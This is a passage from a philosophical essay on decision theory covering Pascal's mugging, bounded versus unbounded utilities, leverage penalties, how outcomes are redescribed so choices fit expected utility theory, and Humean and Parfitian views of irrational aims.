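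If liars are more inclined than honest magicians to name absurd sums, a larger promise should make Pascal more suspicious. But to protect a linear agent, the mugger's credibility would have to fall at least tenfold every time the promise grew tenfold, however large the promise already was. It is hard to see what Pascal could know about magicians that would support such a regular decline.

In Hiller and Hasan's continuation of the dialogue, Pascal proposes a definite rule. His credence that the mugger would deliver $x$ days is

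$$\frac{1}{10^6 \times (x + 1{,}000)}$$

No single promise is then worth more than a millionth of a day. Pascal also guesses that the mugger will promise $x$ days with probability $1/2^x$, which makes the whole deal worth about two billionths of a day. The mugger now introduces his Boss, who will provide $2^x$ further muggers, each silently promising the same $x$ days. The factor of $2^x$ cancels the probability $1/2^x$, so every large value of $x$ contributes close to a millionth of a day. There are infinitely many such values, so the total is infinite. Pascal thinks the story about the Boss has only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion of being true, but the total is still infinite when multiplied by that probability.

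Pascal can switch to a rule under which probabilities fall exponentially, and the total becomes finite again. The mugger complains that Pascal's only reason for the new rule is that the old one would have made him hand over his wallet. Refusing to assign probabilities at all would be just as arbitrary. Pascal could answer this complaint if he had a way of assigning credences that he would have used even without meeting a mugger.

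### Simple promises of enormous size

The best-known candidate is Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its initial probability for every extra bit the program needs. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts with a probability of about one in a million. The result is a prior, an assignment of probabilities made before looking at the evidence, that favours simple hypotheses.

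Program length measures how hard something is to describe, not how much of it there is. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with Knuth's arrow notation for large numbers. One arrow stands for ordinary exponentiation, so $3{\uparrow}3 = 27$. Two arrows stand for repeated exponentiation:

$$3{\uparrow\uparrow}3 = 3^{3^3} = 7{,}625{,}597{,}484{,}987$$

Three arrows repeat that operation, so $3{\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow}3$ is a tower of threes more than 7 trillion layers high. A short program can compute it. If promising this many days instead of three adds 100 bits to the hypothesis, Pascal's credence falls by a factor of about $10^{30}$, while the reward grows by a factor too large to write out in digits.

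Bostrom's mugger doesn't go nearly this far. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, is willing to give a random stranger less than one chance in $10^{18}$ of having such powers, which is enough to answer an offer of $10^{18}$ days. Even an offer to save a googol lives ($10^{100}$) might be answered this way, because a full description of the magician and his universe could easily take more than 332 bits, and $2^{-332}$ is about $10^{-100}$. For a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of a googol), the same reply would require a description longer than a googol bits, which is far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe (about $10^{80}$).

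All the unbounded agents in the table pay a mugger who uses this notation. Even the logarithmic agent pays, because taking the logarithm of $3{\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow}3$ removes only about one layer from a tower of more than 7 trillion 3s.

We could penalise hypotheses for the computing time and memory they need as well as for their length. Yudkowsky called this a hack and doubted that it was true. The penalty would favour the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes much less computing than real galaxies.

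### Sums that never settle

Payoffs that grow faster than their probabilities shrink cause trouble even without a mugger. An agent with a simplicity prior must consider every hypothesis about the consequences of its actions, including that eating breakfast will produce $3{\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow}3$ happy days.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves the precise result. The agent faces an environment that turns each numbered input into a numbered output, and its utility depends on the output. It gives every computable environment that fits its observations a probability above some positive, computable floor. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the sum that defines the expected utility of an untried input doesn't converge to a finite total.

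The proof compares two rates of growth. List all programs in order, and let $B(j)$ be the largest output that any of the first $j$ programs gives for the untried input. No program can calculate $B$, and $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each $j$, take the program with the largest output and turn it into a hypothesis about the environment. This hypothesis reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then delivers an output whose utility has a size of at least $B(j)$. The conversion is mechanical, so a computable function limits how fast the probabilities of these hypotheses can shrink. Since $B$ exceeds that function infinitely often, infinitely many of the hypotheses satisfy

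$$p_j \times |u_j| \ge 1$$

A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more cannot converge, but the expected utility sum always converges if the utility function is bounded. A computable utility function therefore gives well-defined expected utilities under a prior of this kind if and only if it is bounded.

Expected utility theory ranks neither paying the mugger nor refusing above the other, so it does not require the agent to hand over the wallet. But the agent also can't use the theory to choose between eating breakfast and going hungry.

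*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) also shows that the same difficulty arises for an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, such as AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal artificial agent. If AIXI's utility has no computable ceiling in the sense the proof requires, every policy has an expected utility that is infinite or undefined.

The 2009 proof assumes that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions. De Blanc compares this to caring about one's perceptions of family and friends but not about the people themselves. The theorem does not cover someone who cares about real happy days, but that person may still have the problem, because hypotheses about enormous numbers of real days are no harder to state than hypotheses about perceiving them.

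An agent could also avoid the problem by having an uncomputable utility function. If it valued a stream of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that generates it, utility would be unbounded, but every policy would still have a finite expected utility. It is hard to see why anyone who wanted happy days would have such a function. The agent could also exclude some computable hypotheses, but it would need a reason for choosing which ones. De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

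*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes, to give a precise infinite expectation to many prospects whose sums diverge. A small chance of an infinitely valuable gamble then has a smaller expectation than the gamble itself, so the agent can rank the two. The agent would still give up any finite good for either one, even more readily than Pascal would.

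A well-defined utility function also doesn't guarantee that there is a best choice. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that should take an action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. The agent has no optimal policy because its utility function fails a continuity condition.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different reason for doubting the mugger. In a world where one person's decision settles the fate of $X$ people, hardly anyone can be in that person's position. If you don't yet know which person you are, your credence that you are the one should be very low, on the order of $1/X$. That credence falls as fast as the number of lives at stake rises, so the expected number of lives saved stays about the same whatever the mugger promises.

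*Pascal's Muggle* calls this a leverage penalty. The penalty needs adjusting before it applies to Bostrom's Pascal, who is offered more days of his own life rather than power over many other people. Yudkowsky's more abstract version counts positions in a network of causes instead of people. On that version, it would be improbable for one moment in an alley to determine the course of $10^{18}$ later days.

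Yudkowsky's main objection is that the penalty can make an agent impossible to persuade. In the story that gives the essay its title, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. When his victim refuses, he tears a hole in the sky and shows an image of himself at the controls of the simulation. The victim still refuses, because overcoming odds of a googolplex to one would take more than a googol bits of evidence, which no human could ever receive. A few days later, a colleague of the victim finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. They also imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people, so the victim has to reject the equations too.

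Evidence can still change what the victim should do, even if it barely changes what they believe. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth than if not. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, then raises the victim's credence from about $1/X$ to about $10^9/X$. With $X$ lives at stake, paying five dollars saves a billion lives in expectation, so the victim should pay, and would have the same reason to pay if the mugger had named a much larger $X$. This behaviour is far more sensible, but Yudkowsky is still uneasy about someone who pays while practically certain that the offer is false. If the sky opened, Yudkowsky would ask whether the original probability had been a mistake.

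The penalty is less troublesome when the stakes are more ordinary. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the penalty would have us start by giving humanity perhaps a one-in-a-trillion chance of affecting global warming, because so many future people would feel the effects. But about 40 bits of evidence can overcome odds of a trillion to one. Yudkowsky estimates that the initial probability of being among the early humans on whom $10^{80}$ future centuries of life depend is about $10^{-68}$. Overcoming that takes about 226 bits, which we can get by looking around a room. The *Notes* also raises a harder objection, that if infinitely many people exist, every one of them could be in a position to affect $X$ others, and the argument from the scarcity of such positions no longer works.

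Leverage alone also fails to make expected utilities converge. If the chance of saving $X$ lives is exactly $1/X$ for every $X$, each possible number adds one expected life to a sum that never ends. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the simplicity prior. A hypothesis that takes $L$ bits to describe and puts $X$ lives in the agent's hands contributes

$$2^{-L} \times \frac{1}{X} \times X = 2^{-L}$$

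These contributions have a finite sum when the programs are encoded in the standard way. De Blanc's theorem does not apply to this combination because the probabilities now shrink as fast as the stakes grow and have no positive computable lower bound.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* accepts that adopting such priors just to avoid paying muggers looks like motivated reasoning, since we ordinarily form beliefs first and then decide what to do. But it argues that Occam's razor has no better defence. We can't learn from experience without assuming that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones, and we can't use experience to justify that assumption without circularity. This comparison gives the leverage penalty only limited support, because we could make no predictions without some preference for simplicity, whereas someone without a leverage penalty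 can still predict perfectly well. They get into trouble only when they combine their predictions with unbounded utilities, and they could change the utilities instead.

### Rival rewards

The many-muggers reply changes neither the utilities nor the ordinary credences, but the possible rewards for refusing cancel the mugger's offer only if they match it exactly.

Hiller and Hasan try to resolve this difficulty by asking which possibilities the agent has noticed. The mugger draws attention to a strange reward for paying and doesn't mention equally strange rewards for keeping the wallet. Once Pascal notices those rewards too, he can pair each remote possibility on one side with one of equal probability and value on the other, and ignore both. He should still count small probabilities that don't cancel. For example, a drive in a car has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller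 chance of making it better, so he should take the difference into account.

They also deny that the mugger's word counts in his favour. A being who could grant quadrillions of happy days would have little use for ten livres, so the mugger's wanting the wallet is evidence that he has no powers. This seems right, but Pascal needs a different comparison, because the chance that the mugger has powers affects the rewards for both paying and refusing. Pascal's choice depends on whether a being with powers who says "pay me and I will reward you" is more likely to reward payment than refusal.

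If Pascal thinks the promised reward even 1 per cent more likely than the outcome that offsets it, the two sides no longer cancel, and with his credences fixed, a large enough promise will favour paying. Hiller and Hasan's character the Stranger admits that if the two totals differ, perhaps Pascal should accept. The Stranger defends the argument by saying that Pascal has no reason to think either total larger, but this doesn't give Pascal a reason to think them equal.

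### Must a fanatic pay?

Most of these replies assume that anyone willing to take long odds for great rewards will be vulnerable to muggers. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal’s Mugger*, uses two cases to separate that willingness from vulnerability to muggers. In the first, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In the second, a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children promises to release it, for the same pocket change, if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the first offer and accept the second, even if they had equal expected value.

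The proposed explanation is that snow in Los Angeles, however unlikely, fits our understanding of the world, while magic does not. Kaczmarek first considers letting agents ignore any possibility that is far enough, on average, from the models of the world they take seriously. This goes badly wrong when agents are torn between models. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.49 in each of two theories that support different events, and 0.02 in a third theory that supports an event halfway between them. The two leading events can each have an average distance of 102.49, and the middle one about 98. With a cut-off at 100, the agent could ignore both leading events and treat the middle one as certain.

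Kaczmarek therefore adds a condition about credence. A possibility is outlandish if it occurs only in models that together receive a tiny share of the agent's credence. A rational agent may ignore outlandish possibilities, so Pascal may keep his wallet or hand it over. This condition also handles the hole in the sky better than the leverage penalty does, because seeing it would force anyone to take new models seriously, and the possibility would no longer be outlandish.

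The drawback is that such an agent no longer accepts fanaticism without exceptions, since fanaticism applies to any probability above zero, including the probability that magic is real. The rule also still ignores small probabilities, but it applies the cut-off to models of the world instead of single events. Kaczmarek does show, however, that a person can reject muggers without rejecting ordinary long shots.

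### A mugger with realistic odds

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) is a dialogue in which a mugger approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a pint. He says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity, and that the brewery also runs the only laboratory close to a vaccine but is two pounds short on its electricity bill. His story involves no magic or astronomical promises.

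Pascal gives the story of the plague one chance in a billion of being true and, if it is, the story of the brewery one chance in a million. His credence in both is therefore one in a quadrillion ($10^{-15}$). According to published estimates, Earth could remain habitable for another billion years, and with a billion people alive at a time, around ten quadrillion ($10^{16}$) people could still live. Buying the pint therefore saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of dying out early from some other cause. That reduces the expected gain to a tenth of a life, or 2,000 days if a life lasts 20,000 days. Pascal still buys the pint, because his utility is linear and he counts everyone's happiness equally.

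Several of the earlier defences don't help him. Even if a leverage penalty capped his credence at one in ten quadrillion, that would still leave one expected life, or 200 days after the discount for other disasters. Plagues, vaccines and unpaid bills fit our ordinary understanding of the world, so he can't easily dismiss them as outlandish.

Changing the utility function, however, helps much more here than it did against Bostrom's mugger. An agent who looks only at the lives at stake might maximise the expected square root of the number saved. For this agent, a $10^{-17}$ chance that the pint secures all $10^{16}$ lives is worth $10^{-17} \times 10^{8} = 10^{-9}$, a billionth of the value of saving one person for certain. The agent's utility is unbounded, but the mugger can't exploit this by naming a larger number, since he has already counted everyone Earth is likely to support. When the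 stakes have a realistic limit, the shape of the utility function up to that limit matters more than whether the function is bounded.

As Pascal leaves, the mugger warns him that the future of humanity will go on mugging him for the rest of his life, because every action has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe. If Pascal drives to one shop, he passes an important diplomatic building and might collide with an envoy who is about to conclude a peace treaty. Pascal replies that the other shop is dangerous too, since its bright orange packaging might agitate some future leader who shops there, while the first shop's calming blue would not. He proposes to treat the risks as equal. The mugger objects, as one could to the many-muggers reply, that two actions can both be risky without being equally risky.

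Hiller and Hasan say that their defence works here only where the risks are symmetrical, and they believe that at least some are. The two routes to the shops are a plausible example, but a person can't assume symmetry whenever a probability is small. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points to pilots, who train for emergencies that most of them will never meet, and to engineers, who work to keep building collapses to perhaps one per million structures a year. Both have good evidence that their precautions make disaster less likely, while Balfour's shopper has no such evidence about the two routes. At Pascal's figures, a difference in risk of one in a quadrillion between the routes would be worth a tenth of a life, and nobody could measure a difference that small.

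## Whether any behaviour can be made to fit the theory

So far, the outcomes in the mugger's case have been numbers of happy days or of lives saved. The axioms don't require this, and people often care about how a result came about as well as the result itself. Once outcomes can include such details, it is hard to say which details to leave out. Critics of expected utility theory say that, with enough freedom in describing outcomes, any possible behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function.

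The AI researcher Rohin Shah set out a recipe that works for any agent at all, in a debate over whether advanced AI systems would have to pursue goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates it with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Treat each whole history of the world, including every movement the creature makes, as a separate outcome. Then give each history $H$ a utility as follows:

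$$u(H) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the creature acts throughout } H \text{ as it in fact would} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the creature carries on as it does, every history that could result has a utility of 1, so its expected utility is 1 whatever its credences are. No other way of acting can do better, so the creature maximises expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the same is true of an agent that does nothing. This method also works for a Pascal who pays the mugger, one who refuses and one who pays only on certain days.

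Money pumps don't rule out the possibility that any behaviour can be made to fit the theory. Grace imagines a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. Like the victim of a money pump, the traveller ends up where they started with less money, but they got what they wanted, which was to spend time in Paris and then come home. Someone who pays to trade in a circle may likewise have wanted to make that series of trades. The money pump shows a loss only if we assume that they don't care about the trades themselves.

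The recipe is consistent with the representation theorem because it assigns utilities to histories rather than to sums of money. No utility function over sums of money fits the usual choices in Allais's example. But winning nothing in his first choice and winning nothing in his second belong to different histories, so they can have different utilities. If no outcome appears in more than one choice, no two choices can conflict under the axioms.

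### Putting the content back

We could try to refute the recipe by asking what the creature would do in other situations. Suppose it twitches left, then right, then left, and someone suggests that it wants exactly this sequence. We could give it a button that raises its chance of completing the sequence from 50 to 90 per cent. If the creature understands the button but doesn't press it, the suggestion is wrong.

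A full pattern of choices, including choices the agent never faces, can refute any utility function that we write down beforehand, but not the claim that some function fits. This is because Shah's recipe builds a function from what the agent would do in every situation. If the creature ignores the button, we can include that in the history it wants.

The theory can rule out behaviour only if the same outcome can appear in different choices, which requires limiting what utility may depend on. If utility may depend only on the final state of the world, a person who trades in a circle has paid to end up with what they started with. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* likewise holds that stronger conclusions about an agent need some constraint on its utility function. But restricting utility to final states is too severe, because people care whether they kept a promise or won a prize fairly,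 and histories that differ in these ways can end in the same state.

Economists often use a different restriction. According to Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, they usually treat utility as a function of material goods, which lets them derive laws of supply and demand. Philosophers use "utility" to cover everything an agent ultimately cares about. Schwarz accepts that any behaviour fits the philosophers' theory, and thinks it should. For any behaviour, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way, and behaving that way is surely a good means to the goal.

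The recipe also predicts nothing, because we have to know what the creature does before we can write down the function it maximises. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* compares two computer programs that predict a twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world and looks for the action with the highest utility, which makes it longer but no more accurate. A chess program, however, is much easier to predict by asking what someone who wanted to win would do than by working through the code by hand. The *Comment* therefore proposes that a system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. This is a good test of when the description is worth using, but it doesn't help much with Pascal, because we want to know whether paying every mugger or refusing every mugger is irrational, and both are equally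 easy to predict.

Grace's reply bears more directly on rationality. The axioms apply to an agent's behaviour together with its actual preferences and beliefs, so an observer can't show that the agent satisfies them just by inventing preferences that fit its behaviour. In Grace's example, an assistant robot offers to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership with morning classes, then saves $1 by accepting evening-only access. The membership now costs $6 a week and excludes the morning classes the robot paid extra for. The robot may have wanted exactly this series of agreements. But if it really wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these aims differently in different comparisons, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

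Realists, who think that preferences and desires are more than patterns of choice, can give this reply. They can accept that every behaviour is rational for some possible agent and still say that a particular behaviour is irrational for the agent in question. A constructivist who starts from choices alone cannot appeal to inner preferences, so must find another way to decide which outcomes are the same.

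### Maurice's holiday

Shah's recipe is artificial, and we might hope to ban it while still allowing sensible additions to the description of an outcome. John Broome's example of Maurice shows why this is difficult. As Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, tells it, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But if he has to choose between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. Writing $\succ$ for "is preferred to", his preferences are

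$$\text{home} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountaineering} \succ \text{home}$$

These preferences go round in a circle, which transitivity forbids. Yet Maurice's explanation makes sense, and the obvious response is that we have described his options badly. Staying at home instead of visiting Rome is not cowardly, while staying at home instead of mountaineering is. If we count these as two outcomes, the circle becomes a line:

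$$\text{home without cowardice} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountaineering} \succ \text{home out of cowardice}$$

But we can do the same for any agent. If an agent prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, we can split $A$ into "$A$ when the alternative is $B$" and "$A$ when the alternative is $C$", then rank the first above $B$ and $C$ and the second below them. If we are always allowed to do this, no set of choices between pairs of options can violate transitivity.

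Maurice prefers staying at home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity still requires him to prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. But he can never show this preference by choosing, because staying at home is cowardly whenever he could go mountaineering. Broome calls a preference "practical" if the person could actually choose between the two options. If outcomes can be split without restriction, transitivity places no limit on practical preferences.

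### When reason requires indifference

Broome proposed two remedies. We could treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Under either remedy, Maurice's preferences are consistent if cowardice really makes staying at home worse. If it doesn't, he must regard the two ways of staying at home as equally good, and his preferences are circular again.

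Broome concluded that the axioms have content only if reason requires indifference between some outcomes. Moderate Humeans hold that reason forbids only inconsistent combinations of preferences, and that no preference is irrational on its own. But a requirement of indifference forbids a single preference, however well it fits with the agent's others. According to Broome, moderate Humeans must therefore either allow every pattern of practical preferences or stop being Humeans.

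James Dreier defended the moderate view by taking the impractical preferences seriously. We can ask Maurice to imagine staying at home without cowardice and compare that with mountaineering. If he would rather be at home, his preferences are transitive. If he would still rather be on the mountain, or if he had never noticed the circle and doesn't care about cowardice, he is irrational. So transitivity can rule out some preferences without a rule about what Maurice should care about.

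Filipović objects that this test is too permissive. In his example, Herb is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, and his only aim is a higher return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he likes the idea of Fiat next to Renault and hates it next to Volkswagen. He could easily prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, and then he passes Dreier's test. But Herb can't care only about returns and also care which shares appear side by side. If he cares only about returns, he has no grounds for treating Fiat as two different options. If the pairing does matter to him, he has a second aim, and his choices serve it. That aim is very odd, but a Humean can accept odd aims so long as they are coherent.

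Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, agrees with Dreier that Maurice may be rational but thinks the test checks the wrong thing. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. Nothing in her story suggests that she would rather stay at home than go mountaineering under any description, so she fails the test we set for Maurice. This seems easy to repair by splitting Rome into two outcomes, one with homesickness and one without. If she would prefer Rome without homesickness to staying at home, she is consistent too.

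Mamou's own defence of moderate Humeanism separates decision theory from a theory of representation. Decision theory starts from a description of the agent's problem and assumes that it includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice's preferences are irrational if "home", "Rome" and "mountaineering" cover everything that matters to him, but they may be rational if cowardice matters to him too. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete, and decision theory doesn't determine which one is. Mamou thinks the theory of representation should settle that, and that Broome was faulting decision theory and moderate Humeanism for not answering a question that neither is meant to answer.

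This protects the axioms, but it means we can't tell whether Maurice is rational until we have the other theory. Filipović doubts that a good one exists. If agents decide what is relevant, Herb can say that the pairing of shares is relevant to him. If the theory can override their view, it must include a judgment about what they may reasonably care about, which the moderate Humean wanted to avoid.

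Broome's remedies have a similar difficulty, because they require us to know which differences can justify a preference. Filipović gives Maurice a new reason for choosing mountaineering over staying at home. If he stayed, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. We can't know whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse in the relevant sense without knowing whether Maurice may rationally treat it as worse, which was the original question.

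Schwarz has a more basic objection to requirements of indifference. Someone might prefer $x$ to $y$ although reason requires indifference between them. She chooses $x$ whenever she can and would pay to get it. If we insist that her utility function give $x$ and $y$ the same number, we must say that she violates expected utility theory whenever she pays for $x$. Schwarz thinks it is better to say that she does what she should, given her desire, but that the desire is irrational.

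This seems right for a realist. It also shows that Broome's conclusion is too strong, because facts about what an agent wants can give the axioms content even if every want is permissible. Maurice is irrational if he doesn't care about cowardice, whether or not he ought to. The disadvantage is that we can no longer tell whether he is rational by watching which holidays he takes.

### Fine and coarse descriptions

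Buchak raises a related dilemma about how finely expected utility theorists may describe outcomes. If they describe outcomes very finely and put no limits on the utilities, they leave too much open, because we can then credit an agent with many different utility functions and any credences we like. For example, we could say that Pascal is almost certain the mugger is honest but refuses to pay because he hates receiving happy days from muggers.

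If we describe outcomes coarsely, people who seem reasonable can count as irrational under the theory. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses an example by the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest who doesn't want to take the biggest slice of cake available chooses the middle slice when there are three, but the smallest when only the two smaller slices are on offer. If we describe the outcomes only by the size of the guest's slice, no ranking of slices explains both choices.

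Allais's example is harder to deal with in this way. Suppose a draw from 100 tickets determines the outcome of both choices. In the first choice, one ticket gives the gambler nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain. We could call this outcome "nothing, with regret" and say that winning nothing in the second choice, where most tickets lose anyway, brings no regret. The two outcomes then differ, and the usual preferences no longer violate the independence axiom.

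Baccelli and Mongin object that this description is incomplete, because someone who takes the certain $2,400 should also feel regret if one of the 33 tickets worth $2,500 comes up. They also object that the axiom survives only because it no longer applies, as the two choices no longer have the right outcomes in common. When they work the idea out using existing theories of regret and disappointment, they find that it can either preserve the axiom or produce Allais's pattern of choices, but not both.

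Ines, the cautious person whose risk function in Buchak's theory is $r(p) = p^2$, is another test case. She violates independence even though she cares only about years of life. Buchak once thought that any redescription that turned someone like her into an expected utility maximiser would leave too much open, but Pettigrew found one that doesn't. He works out how much each outcome contributes to a prospect's value for Ines, then divides that by the outcome's probability to get a new utility.

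Take a prospect that gives her 3, 5 or 6 more years with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which are the figures in Buchak's example. Ines values it at

$$3 + 0.7^2 \times (5 - 3) + 0.4^2 \times (6 - 5) = 4.14$$

Pettigrew's method multiplies the three original utilities by 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4, giving new utilities of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4. Their ordinary expectation is also 4.14:

$$(0.3 \times 5.1) + (0.3 \times 5.5) + (0.4 \times 2.4) = 4.14$$

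Ines now counts as an expected utility maximiser, but six years of life has a lower utility than three. Worse, the order of the outcomes depends on where we put the zero on her original scale, even though the choice of zero is supposed to make no difference.

| Original utilities of 3, 5 and 6 years | New utilities | Outcome with the highest new utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 2.4 | 5 years |
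| 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 1.2 | 5 years |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0.4 | 6 years |

All three rows represent the same preferences between prospects. In the first row, the longest life has the lowest new utility, and in the second the shortest life does. Buchak accepts that Pettigrew has met the original challenge, but objects that the new numbers mix how much Ines wants each outcome with how she feels about risk. They don't correspond to anything we would recognise as her view of the outcomes. We can make her choices fit expected utility theory, but we then learn less about her from the theory than we did from the risk function.

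### Having been duped

Pascal can use the same strategy against the mugger. Suppose he describes handing over his wallet and getting nothing as losing 10 livres and being duped, and that being duped is as bad for him as losing $c$ happy days. Since he is almost certain to be duped if he pays, his expected gain from paying falls from 99 days to about $99 - c$. He should refuse if being duped is worse for him than losing 99 happy days, and a very proud man might feel this way. But if the mugger raises the promise to $10^{20}$ days, Pascal should refuse only if being duped is worse than losing 9,999 days, or about 27 years. At $10^{30}$ days, it has to be worse than losing about 270 billion years. A fixed dislike of being duped protects Pascal only against promises up to a certain size. He can refuse them all only if his dislike grows without limit as the promises do. People may feel more foolish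 for believing a taller story, but hardly ten times more foolish each time the promise grows tenfold.

Broome's remedies don't settle this question. Falling for a trick is plausibly worse than losing the same money by accident, so Pascal can probably count it as a separate outcome without being irrational, though he might not be able to do the same for paying on a Tuesday. But the remedies only determine which differences between outcomes may matter, and the answer here depends on how much this difference matters.

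We can test whether Pascal's concern about being duped is real by changing the offer. Suppose an honest lottery sells tickets for 10 livres, with a one in 10 quadrillion chance of $10^{18}$ happy days. If Pascal buys a ticket and loses, nobody has duped him. If he values happy days linearly and refused the mugger only because he dislikes being duped, he should buy a ticket, because his expected gain is 99 days. Someone who buys the ticket but refuses the mugger has a real concern about being duped. We would expect him to show it elsewhere too, for instance by paying a little extra to deal with an honest trader.

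If Pascal refuses the lottery as well, hating to be duped doesn't explain his choices. He could say that he would also hate to have wasted money on a hopeless ticket, and find something else to hate about the next offer. Each addition would make one more refusal fit the theory, but only after he had decided to refuse. Dreier warns, in a passage Baccelli and Mongin quote with approval, that a preference that would make someone's choices rational does so only if the person actually has it.

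Pascal also has to apply the new description to both options. If he counts the shame of having believed a liar, he should also count the regret he would feel if he turned away a real magician and later found out. That regret is very unlikely, but if it grows with the size of the prize he missed, it gives him another reason to pay. If Pascal turns down both the mugger and the lottery, he would do better to withdraw his claim that his utility is linear in happy days than to keep adding new outcomes.

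## Whether some aims are irrational in themselves

If Pascal stands by his claim to value happy days linearly, someone who still thinks he should keep his wallet could argue that valuing them linearly is a mistake. Many philosophers doubt that any such argument can work. They think reason can show people that they have chosen the wrong means, or that their preferences conflict, but not that they ultimately want the wrong things.

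The classic statement of this view is David Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). A passion, Hume's word for a desire or emotion, doesn't represent anything, so it can't be true or false, any more than being thirsty or more than five feet tall can. Reason is concerned with truth and falsity, so Hume allows only two ways for a passion to be unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or the person may choose means that won't achieve the end. Even then, the mistake is in the person's judgment. Someone who wants a piece of fruit because they expect it to taste good will stop wanting it when they learn that it doesn't. Without such a mistake, Hume thinks it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

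Expected utility theory permits this preference. Suppose a man gives the scratch a utility of −2 and the destruction of the world a utility of −1. These preferences satisfy every axiom. If he has to choose between the scratch and pressing a button that destroys the world, he maximises expected utility by pressing the button. The theory is a little stricter than Hume because it rules out inconsistent preferences, and inconsistency is not one of his two grounds for criticism. The moderate Humeans agree with the theory on this point.

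On this view, Pascal is rational to pay if his values are consistent and his credence in the mugger's promise is reasonable, because giving up one happy day for an expected 100 happy days is a good means to his end. By the same reasoning, someone whose utilities level off is rational to refuse.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, replied that people have reasons for acting as well as for believing, and that their reasons for acting are seldom their desires themselves. We help someone because they need help, and read a book because it is witty. If a desire is reasonable because something about its object is worthwhile, then a desire for something in no way worth having gives us no reason to act. Parfit calls such a desire irrational, meaning only that it is open to rational criticism, which can be mild or severe.

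Parfit exempts many attitudes from this criticism. It can't be irrational to love cold showers or hate the sound of squeaking chalk, and it isn't irrational to want there to be parsley on the moon, an example Parfit takes from Thomas Nagel and calls "an excellent whim". The criticism is most plausible when people choose between pains or pleasures and already know which is greater.

Parfit imagines a hedonist who cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. During a Tuesday he minds pain as much as anyone, but he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's operation will hurt more, that he will be the one suffering and that the calendar is only a convention. He prefers the agony simply because it will be on a Tuesday, not as penance or to toughen himself up. Parfit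 thinks that the day of the week is no reason at all for this preference.

The man passes both of Hume's tests, since he has no false beliefs and his choices get him what he wants. If he is still irrational, Hume's list of faults is incomplete. Parfit's criticism, like Broome's requirements of indifference, applies to a preference no matter how well it fits with the agent's other preferences.

A Humean could answer that nobody who knew the facts and thought clearly would have such a preference. Parfit replies that this is trivial if "thinking clearly" is defined to exclude the preference, and a guess about human psychology otherwise. Even if the guess were correct, a complete theory of rationality should explain what would be wrong with the preference if someone had it.

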